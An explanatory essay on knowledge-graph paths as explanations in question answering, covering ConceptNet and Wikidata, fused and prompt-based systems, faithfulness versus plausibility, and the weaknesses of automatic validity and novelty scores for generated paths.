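# Knowledge paths as explanations in question answering, and how to assess them

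## Knowledge graphs, paths and two meanings of a good explanation

Some question-answering systems present a chain of facts as the basis for each answer. *Connecting the Dots* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a multiple-choice question: "In what geological feature will you find fungus growing?" The options are a shower stall, toenails, a basement, a forest and a cave. The answer is the cave, and two facts lead to it: fungus grows in caves, and a cave is a geological feature.

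A computer can store each of those facts as a *triple*, which consists of a first entity, a relation and a second entity. "Fungus, found at, cave" is one triple and "cave, is a, geological feature" is another. A *knowledge graph* is a large store of triples. The name comes from the obvious way to draw one, with entities as points and relations as labelled arrows between them. A *knowledge path* is a chain of triples that leads from an entity in the question to a candidate answer, and each triple in the chain is one *hop*. In symbols, Wang and colleagues write a path as

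e_q, r_0, e_1, r_1, …, r_(T−1), e_a

where e_q is the question entity, e_a is the answer entity, the r's are relations and T is the number of hops. When T is 1 the path is a single triple.

The fungus chain fits this definition slightly awkwardly, because "fungus" and "geological feature" both come from the question and "cave" sits between them. Strictly, the chain is two one-hop paths, one from "fungus" to "cave" and one from "geological feature" to "cave". The second follows the "is a" arrow backwards. A reader will naturally take the two paths together as one argument.

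### What the graphs contain

Much of the work on everyday questions like this one uses ConceptNet, a graph of general knowledge whose entities are ordinary words and phrases. In *ConceptNet 5.5*, Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016) counted over 8 million entities and more than 21 million links between them, with a core set of 36 relations such as AtLocation, IsA, UsedFor and Causes. Most of the links come from Wiktionary, the collaborative dictionary. The everyday facts come largely from volunteers on the Open Mind Common Sense project and from players of online games that collect such facts. The graph usually has one entity per word, even if the word has several meanings, so "lead" is a single entity.

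Some of ConceptNet's entries show that volunteers wrote them. The entry for *fungus* lists "your mushroom pizza" as a location and "almost as unpleasant as paying taxes" as a property. The entry for *cave* lists bats among the places where one can find a cave, presumably a true fact entered the wrong way round. It also classes a cave as a "geological formation" and a "land topographical feature" but not as a "geological feature", so the triple that the fungus question needs is missing, at least in those words. Wang and colleagues built their system partly to fill such gaps. It writes paths with a language model instead of only looking them up.

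Wikidata, the other graph that comes up often, is mostly about particular people, places and works. The Wikimedia Foundation hosts it, volunteers and automated programs edit it, and in October 2026 it held more than 123 million entries. A typical fact is "Marie Curie, occupation, chemist". Every entry has its own identifier, so the singer Elvis Presley and the album *Elvis Presley* are separate entries. Wikidata is the natural source for questions about who held which office, and ConceptNet for questions about common knowledge of everyday things such as basements.

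### Two sets of questions

CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so guessing gets 20% right. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, built its 12,247 questions from ConceptNet. They took a source concept and three other concepts that ConceptNet links to it by the same relation. For example, ConceptNet links "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley" to "river" by AtLocation. A crowd worker then wrote three questions, each with a different one of the three concepts as its only correct answer. The worker also added two more wrong options to each question, one from ConceptNet with the same relation to the source concept and one the worker made up.

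This makes paths awkward to use as explanations, because each question is built so that at least four of its five options have a one-hop ConceptNet path from the source concept. In the fungus question, ConceptNet lists toenails, a shower stall and the basement as locations of fungus, as well as the cave. The triple "fungus, found at, cave" is true, but so are the triples for those three wrong options. Only the triple about geological features separates the cave from these options, and ConceptNet lacks it.

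The triple behind a question also does not always match what the question is about. Talmor and colleagues did not show the workers the relation, and the workers often wrote about something else. For example, "What do audiences clap for?" came from an AtLocation triple but is about social convention.

In *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018) modelled the OpenBookQA dataset on the open-book exam. The "book" is a list of 1,326 elementary science facts. Each of the 5,957 questions began with a crowd worker combining one of these facts with a second, commonly known one. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25%. One question asks which of four objects would let the most heat through: new jeans, a steel spoon, cotton candy or a cotton hat. The book includes the fact "metal is a thermal conductor", and the reader has to add that steel is metal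 and that heat travels through thermal conductors.

Mihaylov and colleagues found two reasons for caution about using OpenBookQA to study explanations made of facts, although it looks ideal for that purpose. First, they examined 100 training questions and judged that 21% did not necessarily need the science fact that had prompted them. For example, a worker who started from "clouds produce rain" asked what clouds are like on a rainy day, and people can answer "gray" from everyday experience. Second, simple neural baselines, including one that used only the answer options and ignored the question, scored up to 48%, nearly double the rate for guessing. Evidently, a system can do fairly well on OpenBookQA without the facts that are supposed to justify its answers.

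People score about 89% on CommonsenseQA and close to 92% on OpenBookQA. In 2018 the best baseline on CommonsenseQA, a fine-tuned language model named BERT-large, scored 56%. Language models now beat average human accuracy on many popular benchmarks, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes. But a high score doesn't show how a model reached its answers. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran 23 models on four other commonsense datasets and found that the scores consistently predicted performance on only a narrow subset of tasks that call for similar reasoning. So it would be useful to examine something besides the answer.

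### What a path is supposed to add

When a system prints a path along with an answer such as "E: cave", the reader can check whether each triple is true and bears on the question, instead of having only the answer to check. Wang and colleagues argue that language models may get a question right for the wrong reasons, which makes them "highly uninterpretable", whereas knowledge graphs supply structured evidence and with it "higher interpretability". In *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering*, Aglionby and Teufel (2022) criticize how this works in practice, but they agree that a model that outputs the facts it used can earn more trust and is easier to debug.

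Part of this claim is hard to dispute. Anyone can see that "toenail, is a, geological feature" is false, but nobody can check the long list of numbers that a language model computes internally in the same way. However, checking a path tells a reader something about the model only if the path had something to do with the answer. Aglionby and Teufel's version, which refers to "the facts it used", therefore depends mainly on whether the model used the facts in the path.

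### Plausibility and faithfulness

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's answer. (Other authors write "fidelity" for much the same thing.)

An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an extra component that writes out a reason for each decision, after training on reasons that people wrote. Its output will tend to sound right because it was trained to sound like a person's reason, but nothing guarantees that it matches how the system decided. They think this mismatch can be dangerous. The worst case may be a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes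 the persuasive but unfaithful explanation given with it for the model's actual reasoning.

The reverse can happen too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) considers a setup in which one model describes a network's internal state in words and another rebuilds the state from those words. The two models could end up using a private code, in which case the second would succeed in rebuilding the state from text that no human could understand.

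Jacovi and Goldberg rule out measuring faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Raters can report only how convincing they find it, which is plausibility. For a similar reason, Jacovi and Goldberg reject comparison with a human-written "correct" explanation, since this brings in assumptions about what the model *should* have done. An explanation ought to work for the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

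The argument seems right, but it only excludes people who grade an explanation by looking at it. People can still run experiments on the model that provide evidence about faithfulness. Some recent evidence suggests that plausibility and faithfulness do differ when tested. In experiments with image models, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that training methods that made explanations more plausible improved their faithfulness less consistently, and that neither property could be inferred from the other.

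Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that a system's design does not exempt it from evaluation, and that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking like any other. This matters for path-based systems because many of them compute an *attention weight* for each path, a learned number that sets how much the path counts in a weighted sum. The path with the largest weight may not be the reason for the answer, because the weight only compares that path with the other paths, and the sum as a whole may have little effect on the answer.

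Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the computation it describes and so loses information, which means the two will differ on some inputs. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. For instance, path explanations might be fairly faithful on questions that the language model cannot answer alone, and hardly faithful at all on questions that it can.

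Faithfulness is a matter of degree, so it needs a measure, but researchers have not agreed on one. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their proof covers explanations that score or select parts of an input, and a path selected from retrieved facts is at least closely similar. Two of the measures are simple enough to apply to the cave example. Suppose a system gives "cave" a probability of 0.90 given the question and all the retrieved facts, 0.88 given only the path, and 0.89 given everything except the path.

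One measure is how much the probability falls when the model is given only the explanation. It falls by 0.02, and a small fall counts in the explanation's favour. The other measure is how much the probability falls when the explanation is removed. It falls by 0.01, and here a small fall counts against the explanation. Both results are correct, because the path was sufficient for the answer but not necessary. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "accurately reflects the model" leaves several choices open, and that whoever runs the test has to justify those choices for the intended use.

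### The cave again

Suppose a system picks "cave" and prints the path "fungus, found at, cave; cave, is a, geological feature". Both triples are true and relevant to the question. But "cave" is the only one of the five options that is a geological feature, so a *text encoder* (the language model that turns the question and a candidate answer into a vector) could favour it because of the words "geological feature" alone. It would then favour "cave" just as much if the question were about bats or graffiti, and the path would be a good argument that played no part in the decision. Aglionby and Teufel argue that this is always a risk in systems that score answers with a text encoder and a *graph encoder* (the component that turns graph facts into a vector) together, because the text encoder can do its own reasoning, which an explanation drawn from the graph encoder leaves out.

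Suppose another system picks "cave" and prints "fungus, is a, mineral; mineral, found at, cave". If we remove the path, the system's answer changes to "basement". A teacher would mark the explanation wrong, since fungus is not a mineral. But as far as this experiment shows, the path is why the system answered "cave", and a developer would find it useful because it warns that the system may get other questions about fungus wrong. Aglionby and Teufel go further and hold that plausibility is useful only in a faithful explanation.

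That is a developer's view, and probably too strong as a general rule. A true path helps a student who wants to know why "cave" is correct, whichever component picked the answer, because it teaches her something about caves. She would go wrong only if she took the path as evidence about the system and therefore trusted its next answer.

Evidence about knowledge paths therefore has to answer three questions. The first is whether the path is good, meaning that it is *valid*, with facts that are true or sensible, and *relevant* to the question asked. The second is whether it helps a person, for example to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones. The third is whether the model relied on the path, so that a different path, or none, would have led it to a different answer. An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Jacovi and Goldberg show with an invented case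 that an explanation can help people without being faithful. In their example, a system highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon do better at spotting errors, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

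## How paths are found or generated, and where they enter the answer

A model can rely on a path only if the path can affect the answer, so it matters where the path enters the computation. There are three main arrangements, and the path shown to the user may look the same in all of them. A *fused model* turns each path into a vector and scores the answer options using those vectors and the output of a text encoder. Other systems write the paths into the prompt of a large language model, which then produces the answer. A third kind of system walks through the graph from entity to entity and gives the entity it stops at as the answer, with no separate scoring step.

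### Fused models

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested an early example, KagNet, on CommonsenseQA. Given a question and one answer option, KagNet finds the ConceptNet entities mentioned in each and collects the paths of up to three hops between them. Many of these paths are junk, so KagNet estimates how credible each triple is, multiplies the estimates along each path and drops paths whose product falls below a threshold. A small neural network then reads each remaining path triple by triple and turns it into a vector. KagNet adds up the path vectors, weighted by attention, and a final network converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. KagNet scores every option this way and picks the one with the highest score. Lin and colleagues write that the attention scores make the model "transparent and interpretable".

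Wang and colleagues use a simpler version of this design, and its arithmetic makes clear what an attention weight can and cannot tell a user. The text encoder turns the question and one option into a vector c. Each path becomes a vector p, and the model adds the path vectors up, each multiplied by its attention weight α:

k = α_1 p_1 + α_2 p_2 + … + α_n p_n

The weights are positive and sum to 1. The score of option a for question q is

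f(q, a) = W[c; k] + b

where [c; k] is the two vectors placed end to end, W is a learned row of numbers and b is a learned constant.

Because this score is linear, it splits exactly into a text term and a path term. If W_c is the part of W that multiplies the text vector and W_k the part that multiplies the path vector, then

f(q, a) = W_c·c + α_1(W_k·p_1) + … + α_n(W_k·p_n) + b

Each path therefore contributes its attention weight times a second number, W_k·p, which can be large, close to zero or negative. A system that displays the path with the highest attention weight does not account for this second number.

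This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the fungus question had only the options "cave" and "basement", and the model had two paths for each, one from "fungus" and one from "geological feature". The constant b is the same for both options, so it can be left out.

| | Cave | Basement |
|---|---|---|
| Text term | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| Path from "fungus" (weight × value) | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
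| Path from "geological feature" (weight × value) | 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| Score | 2.38 | 1.78 |

The model picks "cave" and displays the path "fungus, found at, cave". That path has 80% of the attention but adds only 0.08 to the score for "cave", which leads by 0.60. The path with less attention adds nearly four times as much. Together, the two path terms add 0.38 to the score for "cave" and 0.58 to the score for "basement", so without the text term the model would have picked "basement".

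Deleting the path that the system showed as its reason raises the score for "cave" to 3.50, so that path was lowering the score. Because the weights must sum to 1, the other path's weight rises from 0.2 to 1 and its contribution rises from 0.30 to 1.50.

The split into a text term and a path term is also less clean than it looks, because the attention weights themselves depend on the text. Wang and colleagues compute a path's raw weight from the text vector and the path vector together,

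c·tanh(W_att p + b_att)

and then rescale the raw weights so that they sum to 1. If a different wording of the question reversed the two weights for "cave", the path term would jump from 0.38 to 1.22 although both paths had stayed the same. So part of what the formula books under "paths" is really the text encoder's doing. And if an option has only one path, that path gets a weight of 1 however irrelevant it is.

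The path vector may also leave out things that the reader sees. For paths retrieved from ConceptNet, Wang and colleagues build the vector from the first entity, the last entity and the product of the relation vectors. This leaves out the entities in the middle, and it loses the order of the relations because multiplication gives the same result in any order. If the system prints "magazine, is a, book; book, at location, bookstore", a reader will see "book" as the link that makes the argument work, but any other entity in that position would have given the same vector.

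The same is true of MHGRN. *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced this model to handle the number of paths, which grows exponentially with the number of hops. MHGRN passes messages along all the paths at once without listing them. Each message is the starting entity's vector, transformed once for every relation on the path. A path's attention weight depends on the text, the sequence of relations and whether each end of the path belongs to the question, the option or neither. To display a path, MHGRN takes the option entity with the highest weight, then the path length with the highest weight, and then the most attended path of that length ending at that entity. The paper gives the example of a path from "child" to "schoolroom" through "classroom", where again "classroom" matters only in that the links through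 it exist.

Other fused models mix text and graph so thoroughly that the score has no separate term for the graph's contribution. In KagNet the text vector goes into the "graph" vector, and the final scorer is a nonlinear network. *QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) went further by adding the question and option to the graph as an extra node, linked to every entity they mention. A language model first rates how relevant each entity is to the text, and the system keeps the top 200. A graph neural network then updates every node from its neighbours, and after a few rounds the vector for "cave" also carries information about the wording of the question. The final score comes from a nonlinear network with three inputs: the original text vector, the text node after the updates, and a summary of the graph. Yasunaga and colleagues mixed text and graph in this way to handle questions with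 words such as "not". On questions with negation their model gained 4.6 points over a language model alone, whereas earlier fused models gained 0.6.

Graph encoders of this kind may do something much cruder than follow paths. *GNN is a Counter?* (2021) reports that a very simple module that counts things in the graph outperformed all existing graph neural network modules on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. The more elaborate modules could therefore have got their accuracy by counting, though this doesn't prove that counting is all they do. In a model that counts, a displayed path is just one of the items counted.

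So a path from a fused model guarantees little. If the system retrieved the path, its triples are in the graph, and if the system displays the most attended path, that path had the largest weight. But the path may not have raised the chosen option's score, and even if it did, the option might have won without it. Developers of linear models could easily give more information by printing each path's contribution next to the text term, as in the table above, though the text would still affect those figures through the weights.

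### Writing a path with a language model

All the models described so far look up existing paths. Because ConceptNet has gaps, Wang and colleagues built a model that generates a path between any two entities.

They began by making training data from ConceptNet. They removed relations they considered uninformative, such as RelatedTo, Synonym and Antonym, and added a reversed copy of each remaining relation so that paths could follow relations in either direction. They then sampled paths by taking random walks of one to three hops. Each walk starts at an entity, and each hop moves to a random neighbour and picks one of the relations that link the two, without using the same relation twice in a walk. They collected about 2.8 million paths by starting from entities across the graph, and a smaller set of 100,000 to 134,000 paths per dataset by starting only from entities in the training questions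 and options.

Next they fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 117 million parameters, on the walks written out as text. Each training example starts with the last entity of the path, followed by a separator and then the path from its beginning. For a path from "fungus" to "cave", the model is given "cave", the separator and "fungus", and has to predict the rest. Because a language model generates text from left to right, putting the target first lets it generate a path that leads there.

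To answer a question, the system finds the entities in the question and in each option, and the generator produces one path for each pair of question and option entities. The generator uses greedy decoding, always adding the most probable next piece of text. For a question about where to find magazines alongside other printed works, it linked "magazine" to the correct option with "magazine, is a, book; book, at location, bookstore". The system then averages GPT-2's internal vectors over the whole sequence to get the path vector, and computes the attention sum and linear score as before.

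The generator in this procedure writes a path to every option, right or wrong, because it receives the option as its target. It writes a path from "geological feature" to "toenails" just as it writes one to "cave". The existence of a path is therefore not evidence for an answer, and a user who sees only the path to the winning option doesn't see the competing paths.

The generator also sees only the two entities, not the question. "Where does fungus grow?" and "Where does fungus never grow?" would get the same path from "fungus" to "cave". Training on the questions doesn't change this, because the generator's parameters stay fixed, which Wang and colleagues found worked best. A path can therefore fit the question only through the attention weights or by chance.

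The generator raised accuracy. The table shows the percentage of test questions the system answered correctly using RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, as its text encoder.

| Paths given to the model | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.69 | 64.80 |
| Retrieved | 69.59 | 65.20 |
| Generated | 71.55 | 68.40 |
| Generated and retrieved | 72.68 | 71.20 |
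| From a generator trained from scratch | 68.75 | 65.50 |

The full system gained 4.0 points on CommonsenseQA, or about 50 of the 1,241 test questions, and 6.4 points on OpenBookQA, or 32 of 500. With only a fifth of the CommonsenseQA training data, the gain was 8.4 points, so the paths helped more when the text encoder had learnt less. They helped much less when the encoder was also given relevant sentences. On OpenBookQA, a version of RoBERTa that received written science facts scored 78.40 without paths and 79.15 with the full system. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. By 2020, a language model with 11 billion parameters had already scored 79.1 on the official CommonsenseQA leaderboard, against 75.6 for the best single model that used the generator.

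The last row of the table is the most informative. Wang and colleagues trained this variant on walks from the same graph, with the same architecture, but started from random parameters instead of GPT-2's. Nearly all of the gain disappeared. They conclude that a generator trained from scratch roughly reproduces what the graph already contains, and that GPT-2 adds knowledge from the large body of text it learnt from. That is plausible, and the paths from the scratch generator do look worse. For the magazine question, it generated "magazine, is a, magazine; magazine, at location, bookstore".

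But the gain may not come only from the words in the path. The path vector is an average of GPT-2's internal vectors, which may also carry other things GPT-2 has learnt about fungus and caves, including how well the two go together. In that case, the system gained from having a second language model, and the path was partly a by-product. The accuracy figures fit both explanations, and telling them apart requires experiments that change the paths.

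### Paths in a language model's prompt

Since about 2023, most new systems have kept the path as text and put it in the prompt of a large language model. A review by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Position*, compares the graph in such systems to an open book that the model consults as it answers. The systems are usually tested on questions about named people and places. Two common datasets are WebQSP and the harder CWQ, whose questions need up to four hops through Freebase, a graph of about 88 million entities that is similar to Wikidata.

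*Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) splits question answering into planning, retrieval and reasoning. Asked what type of government the country with the Northern District has, a fine-tuned language model first writes a plan made up only of relations, from a district to its country and then from the country to its form of government. A search program follows this plan through the graph and returns every path that fits, here one from "Northern District" through "Israel" to "parliamentary system". The language model then reads the retrieved paths and writes an answer with an explanation. To train the planner, Luo and colleagues found the shortest paths in the graph between the entities in each training question and its answer, then used the relations along those paths as example plans.

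They call the plans and the reasoning "faithful", but mostly mean that the plans match paths that exist in the graph. This does not make the plans or the reasoning faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

Still, the paths in this design clearly matter on average. Luo and colleagues measured F1, which combines the share of the system's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it found. Without paths, F1 fell from 70.8 to 49.7 on WebQSP and from 56.2 to 33.8 on CWQ. Some of this drop may be due to training, since the model had learnt to expect paths in its prompt. But ChatGPT, which had no such training, also improved when it received the same paths, from 67% to 82% of WebQSP questions. Random paths reduced F1 on WebQSP to 35.2, well below the result with no paths at all, so the model evidently took notice of them. (On CWQ, random paths were slightly better than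 none, at 37.6, although Luo and colleagues write as if they had done worse on both.)

These effects are much larger than the few points that paths added to fused models. But ChatGPT could already answer about two thirds of the questions without a path. When it answers one of these and prints a path, the output doesn't show whether the answer came from the path or from the model's *parametric knowledge*, meaning what it can recall from its weights.

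An example from Luo and colleagues shows how a path can fall short as an explanation even when it is in the prompt and leads to the right answer. The question asks for the home stadium of the team that won baseball's 1946 World Series. The search returned two paths, which both run from the 1946 World Series to the St. Louis Cardinals and then, by the same relation, to a stadium. The first ends at Busch Stadium and the second at Roger Dean Stadium. The model correctly answered "Busch Stadium" and gave the first path as its reason, but nothing in the two paths favours one stadium over the other. The explanation omits whatever led the model to choose Busch Stadium, perhaps stored knowledge that the Cardinals play there.

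In *Reasoning on Graphs*, the model generates its plan before any graph search. *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the language model to guide the search one hop at a time, with no extra training. At each hop, a program lists the relations attached to the current entities, and the model keeps the three most promising. The program then lists the entities those relations lead to, and the model again keeps three. Next, the model judges whether the paths so far are enough to answer the question. If they are, it answers; otherwise, the search goes one hop deeper. If the paths are still not enough after three hops, the model answers from its own knowledge. A question can take up to 22 calls to the model.

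Because of this last rule, some answers have no path behind them. Sun and colleagues examined the correct answers on three datasets and found that roughly 20% came from the model's own knowledge alone and about 7% from a mixture of that knowledge and the paths. Their example of a mixture is a question about the majority party in the country whose capital is Canberra. The graph had no triple for the majority party, but the search reached "Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese", and the model supplied Albanese's party from memory. The path is true and relevant but stops one step short of the answer, which a user could easily notice. It is harder to notice when the path contains an answer that the model could have given without it. There must be many such answers, since ChatGPT answered 62% of the WebQSP questions with no graph, against 76% with *Think-on-Graph*. The remaining 73% or so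 of correct answers is therefore best read as an upper limit on how many depended on the paths.

Sun and colleagues make a good case for a more modest use of paths, to find errors in the graph. Their system gave the wrong name for the spring training stadium of the Philadelphia Phillies, a baseball team. The displayed path led to a triple with an outdated name for the stadium, which a person could then correct. This works even if the model didn't need the path, because the outdated triple is still an error in the graph.

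Successors have made the paths themselves a target of training. In *Explore-on-Graph*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) first trained small language models to imitate long chains of reasoning about graphs that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had written. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. At first the reward was simply the F1 of the final answer. In a second stage they added a path reward, the fraction of triples in a reference path that the model mentions in its reasoning:

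total reward = answer reward + α × path reward

Here α is a constant that sets how much weight the path gets. When a dataset had no reference path, Yan and colleagues searched the graph for paths between the question entities and the correct answer, then had Gemini discard those that made no sense for the question.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, *Explore-on-Graph* answered 86.6% of CWQ questions correctly, compared with 62.6% for *Reasoning on Graphs* and 76.2% for the best 2025 system in the comparison. GPT-5 scored 74.1% when given the same questions and graph facts. In a separate test on CWQ, leaving out the path reward lowered F1 from 73.9 to 70.8, so rewarding good paths seems to have improved the answers too.

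The path reward, which Yan and colleagues describe as scoring how "faithfully" the reasoning follows the correct path, counts a triple if its two entities and its relation all appear somewhere in the reasoning text. For the triple "Google, employee, Carol", the sentence "Carol is not a Google employee" would therefore earn full credit. Copying out every fact in the prompt would too, although the models don't seem to have learnt to do this, since the path reward made their outputs on CWQ about a quarter shorter. A larger problem is that the reward acts on what the model writes. It makes the model more likely to mention the triples that a good argument would contain, which makes the displayed path more convincing, but it is unclear whether the model also comes to depend on those triples.

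Another line of work restricts the text that the model can produce. *Decoding on Graphs* (Yan et al., 2025) describes a method that forces the model's chains of facts to follow the graph as it writes them. This prevents invented triples, which helps anyone who checks the path, but the model may still have settled on the answer first and then found a permitted chain that leads to it.

### Walking to the answer

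If a system can answer only by following a path through the graph, the path it displays is how it got its answer. Suppose it starts at "Northern District", follows one relation to "Israel" and another to "parliamentary system", and returns that entity without calling a language model. Anyone with the graph can repeat these steps by hand, and changing the last triple to "Israel, form of government, monarchy" would change the answer to "monarchy".

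Luo and colleagues tested something close to this when they removed the reasoning step from their system and returned the end points of all the retrieved paths as answers. The end points included 80% of the correct answers on WebQSP and 68% on CWQ, more than the full system found. But only 47% of the returned answers were correct on WebQSP and 19% on CWQ, so F1 was lower, at 49.6 and 22.3, against 70.8 and 56.2 for the full system. Taking a majority vote among the end points made little difference. The language model's main job was evidently to choose among the end points, as in the case of the two stadiums, and a printed path doesn't explain that choice.

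Systems that translate the question into a formal database query have the same advantage as a walk, since the answer is whatever the query returns. A query can also narrow the results with conditions such as "the earliest" or "before 1950". In the figures that Luo and colleagues collected, the best query-based system had an F1 of 76.2 on WebQSP, compared with 70.8 for their own system, but the query-based systems were far behind on CWQ. A query fails completely if the system writes it incorrectly or if the graph lacks a fact it needs. In the case of Australia's majority party, a language model could have filled that gap.

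This design is rare for everyday knowledge because it needs a nearly complete graph and questions that translate neatly into relations. In the fungus question, a walk from "fungus" along "found at" reaches three wrong options as well as the cave, with no way to choose among them. A walk from "geological feature" never reaches the cave.

Even when a walk succeeds, the path shows which triples led to the answer but not why the system chose those relations. In most recent systems, a language model chooses them by a process that remains hidden. The path may also be an unsound argument for the answer. To illustrate a plan, Luo and colleagues use the question "Who is the child of Alice?" and the relations "married to" and "father of", which lead from Alice to her husband Bob and then to Charlie. A system that returns "Charlie" did follow that path, and would have answered differently if Bob's child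 had been someone else. But the answer is wrong if Charlie is Bob's child from an earlier marriage.

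## Automatic scores for validity and novelty

A model that generates its own paths can produce false ones, and checking thousands of paths by hand is slow. Wang and colleagues therefore began with five automatic measures. They applied them to two versions of their path generator, one initialized from GPT-2 and the other with random parameters.

- *Connection* is the percentage of paths that actually lead from the question entity to the option entity.
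- *Valid entity* is the percentage of entities in the paths that appear in ConceptNet.
- *Valid relation* is the same percentage for relations.
- The *completion score* comes from another model, Bilinear AVG, which estimates how likely a triple is to be true. Wang and colleagues score only the triples that ConceptNet lacks, and average the scores over each path.
- *Novelty* is the percentage of paths with at least one triple that ConceptNet lacks.

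| Dataset and generator | Connection | Valid entity | Valid relation | Completion score (× 100) | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, pretrained | 97.33 | 98.64 | 100.00 | 59.31 | 75.82 |
| CommonsenseQA, from scratch | 91.16 | 97.78 | 100.00 | 53.27 | 58.18 |
| OpenBookQA, pretrained | 96.03 | 99.21 | 100.00 | 57.74 | 78.93 |
| OpenBookQA, from scratch | 96.01 | 97.97 | 100.00 | 50.62 | 53.81 |

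The first three measures check form. Both generators learnt from ConceptNet walks, so their use of ConceptNet's vocabulary is unsurprising. The term "valid" is too strong, because a false triple built from familiar parts passes. Only the last two measures clearly separate the generators on both datasets.

### Three paths by hand

One CommonsenseQA question asks what you should try to do with the world if you want harmony, and the correct answer is "make peace". The generator trained from scratch linked "harmony" to "make peace" through "committing perjury". This path means that committing perjury is used for harmony and causes people to make peace. The table lists it with two paths from the fungus question. The table is based on the assumption that ConceptNet does not include peace as an effect of perjury.

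| Path | Connected? | Relations in ConceptNet | Novel? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fungus, at location, cave | Yes | 1 of 1 | No | Yes |
| geological feature, reverse of "is a", cave | Yes | 1 of 1 | Yes | Yes |
| harmony, reverse of "used for", committing perjury, causes, make peace | Yes | 2 of 2 | Yes | No |

Connection and valid relation are both 100%, and novelty is 67%. If we replace the first path with "fungus, is a, cave", which is false and which ConceptNet presumably lacks, connection and valid relation stay at 100% and novelty rises to 100%. If we instead replace the perjury path with a true fact that ConceptNet already contains, novelty falls to 33%.

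The pretrained generator did much better on the harmony question. Its path goes through "make better world", which people do for the sake of harmony and which requires making peace. This path gets the same connection and valid relation scores as the one about perjury.

### Connection and novelty as evidence

A high connection rate sounds like an achievement, but the generator writes paths to wrong options too, so the higher the rate, the less a connection reveals about the answer. In CommonsenseQA, Wang and colleagues treat each option as a single entity, so one path in five leads to the right answer. Suppose that the pretrained generator's rate of 97.33% holds across all five options and, to be as generous as possible, that every failure fell on a wrong option. The probability that a connected option is right would then be

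0.20 / 0.9733 = 0.205

Learning that a path exists would raise the chance that an option is right from 20% to at most 20.5%. A generator that connected the question only to right answers would have a connection rate of 20%, which would be a very poor score in the table.

Novelty has a different problem. A triple can be missing from ConceptNet because it is false, because nobody entered it, or because ConceptNet words it differently. *Commonsense mining as knowledge base completion* (Jastrzębski, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of "egg, is a, food", which counts as new only because the training data words it as "egg, is a, type of food".

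Novel triples are also easy to produce without any understanding. Liang and McGuinness (2021), in *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Term Definitions*, extracted about 1.4 million candidate triples from dictionary definitions by matching parts of speech. When checking for novelty, they ignored differences in word endings and word order, so that a triple was less likely to count as novel just because it was reworded. About 99% of the candidates were still novel, and many were nonsense. Liang and McGuinness therefore also report the share of triples that are both valid and novel, which is a more useful figure.

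Path length also affects novelty, because one missing triple makes a whole path novel. If each triple had an independent 40% chance of being missing, 40% of one-hop paths would be novel, 64% of two-hop paths and 78% of three-hop paths. Wang and colleagues attribute the pretrained generator's higher novelty to knowledge from GPT-2. That may be largely right, but part of the gap could come from length alone. In five of the 13 pairs of example paths they print, the scratch generator's path is shorter, and in none is it longer. Reporting the share of novel triples would help to settle this.

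### How the completion model scores a triple

The completion score is the only one of the five measures that tries to assess truth. Li, Taheri and colleagues (2016), in *Commonsense Knowledge Base Completion*, built Bilinear AVG to suggest additions to ConceptNet. The model averages the word vectors in each phrase, so "make better world" becomes a single vector. It passes this vector through a small learned transformation to get a vector u. Each relation R has its own learned matrix M_R, and the score of a triple is

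score = u_1ᵀ M_R u_2

where u_1 and u_2 stand for the first and second entity. A logistic function then converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Averaging discards word order, so "race horse" and "horse race" get the same vector.

Li and colleagues trained the model on ConceptNet triples and false triples. They made each false triple by replacing one part of a true triple with the same part of another triple, chosen at random. The test set had 1,200 of ConceptNet's most trusted triples and 1,200 false ones made in the same way. The best version got 92.5% right, and a person got about 95% on a sample of 100 similar triples.

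Some sample scores on a demonstration page at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC) look sensible. "Drive fast, causes, accident" gets 0.99 and "drive fast, used for, accident" gets 0.16. Others are less convincing. "Gift, is a, birthday party" gets 0.44, and in Li and colleagues' own examples "bus, capable of, train service" gets 0.63. Wang and colleagues count any score above 0.5 as positive, so the bus triple would pass.

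Such errors are likely because a random swap usually produces something absurd, so a model can do well on the test by learning which words tend to go together. A fluent path generator makes different mistakes, often combining related words in a false claim.

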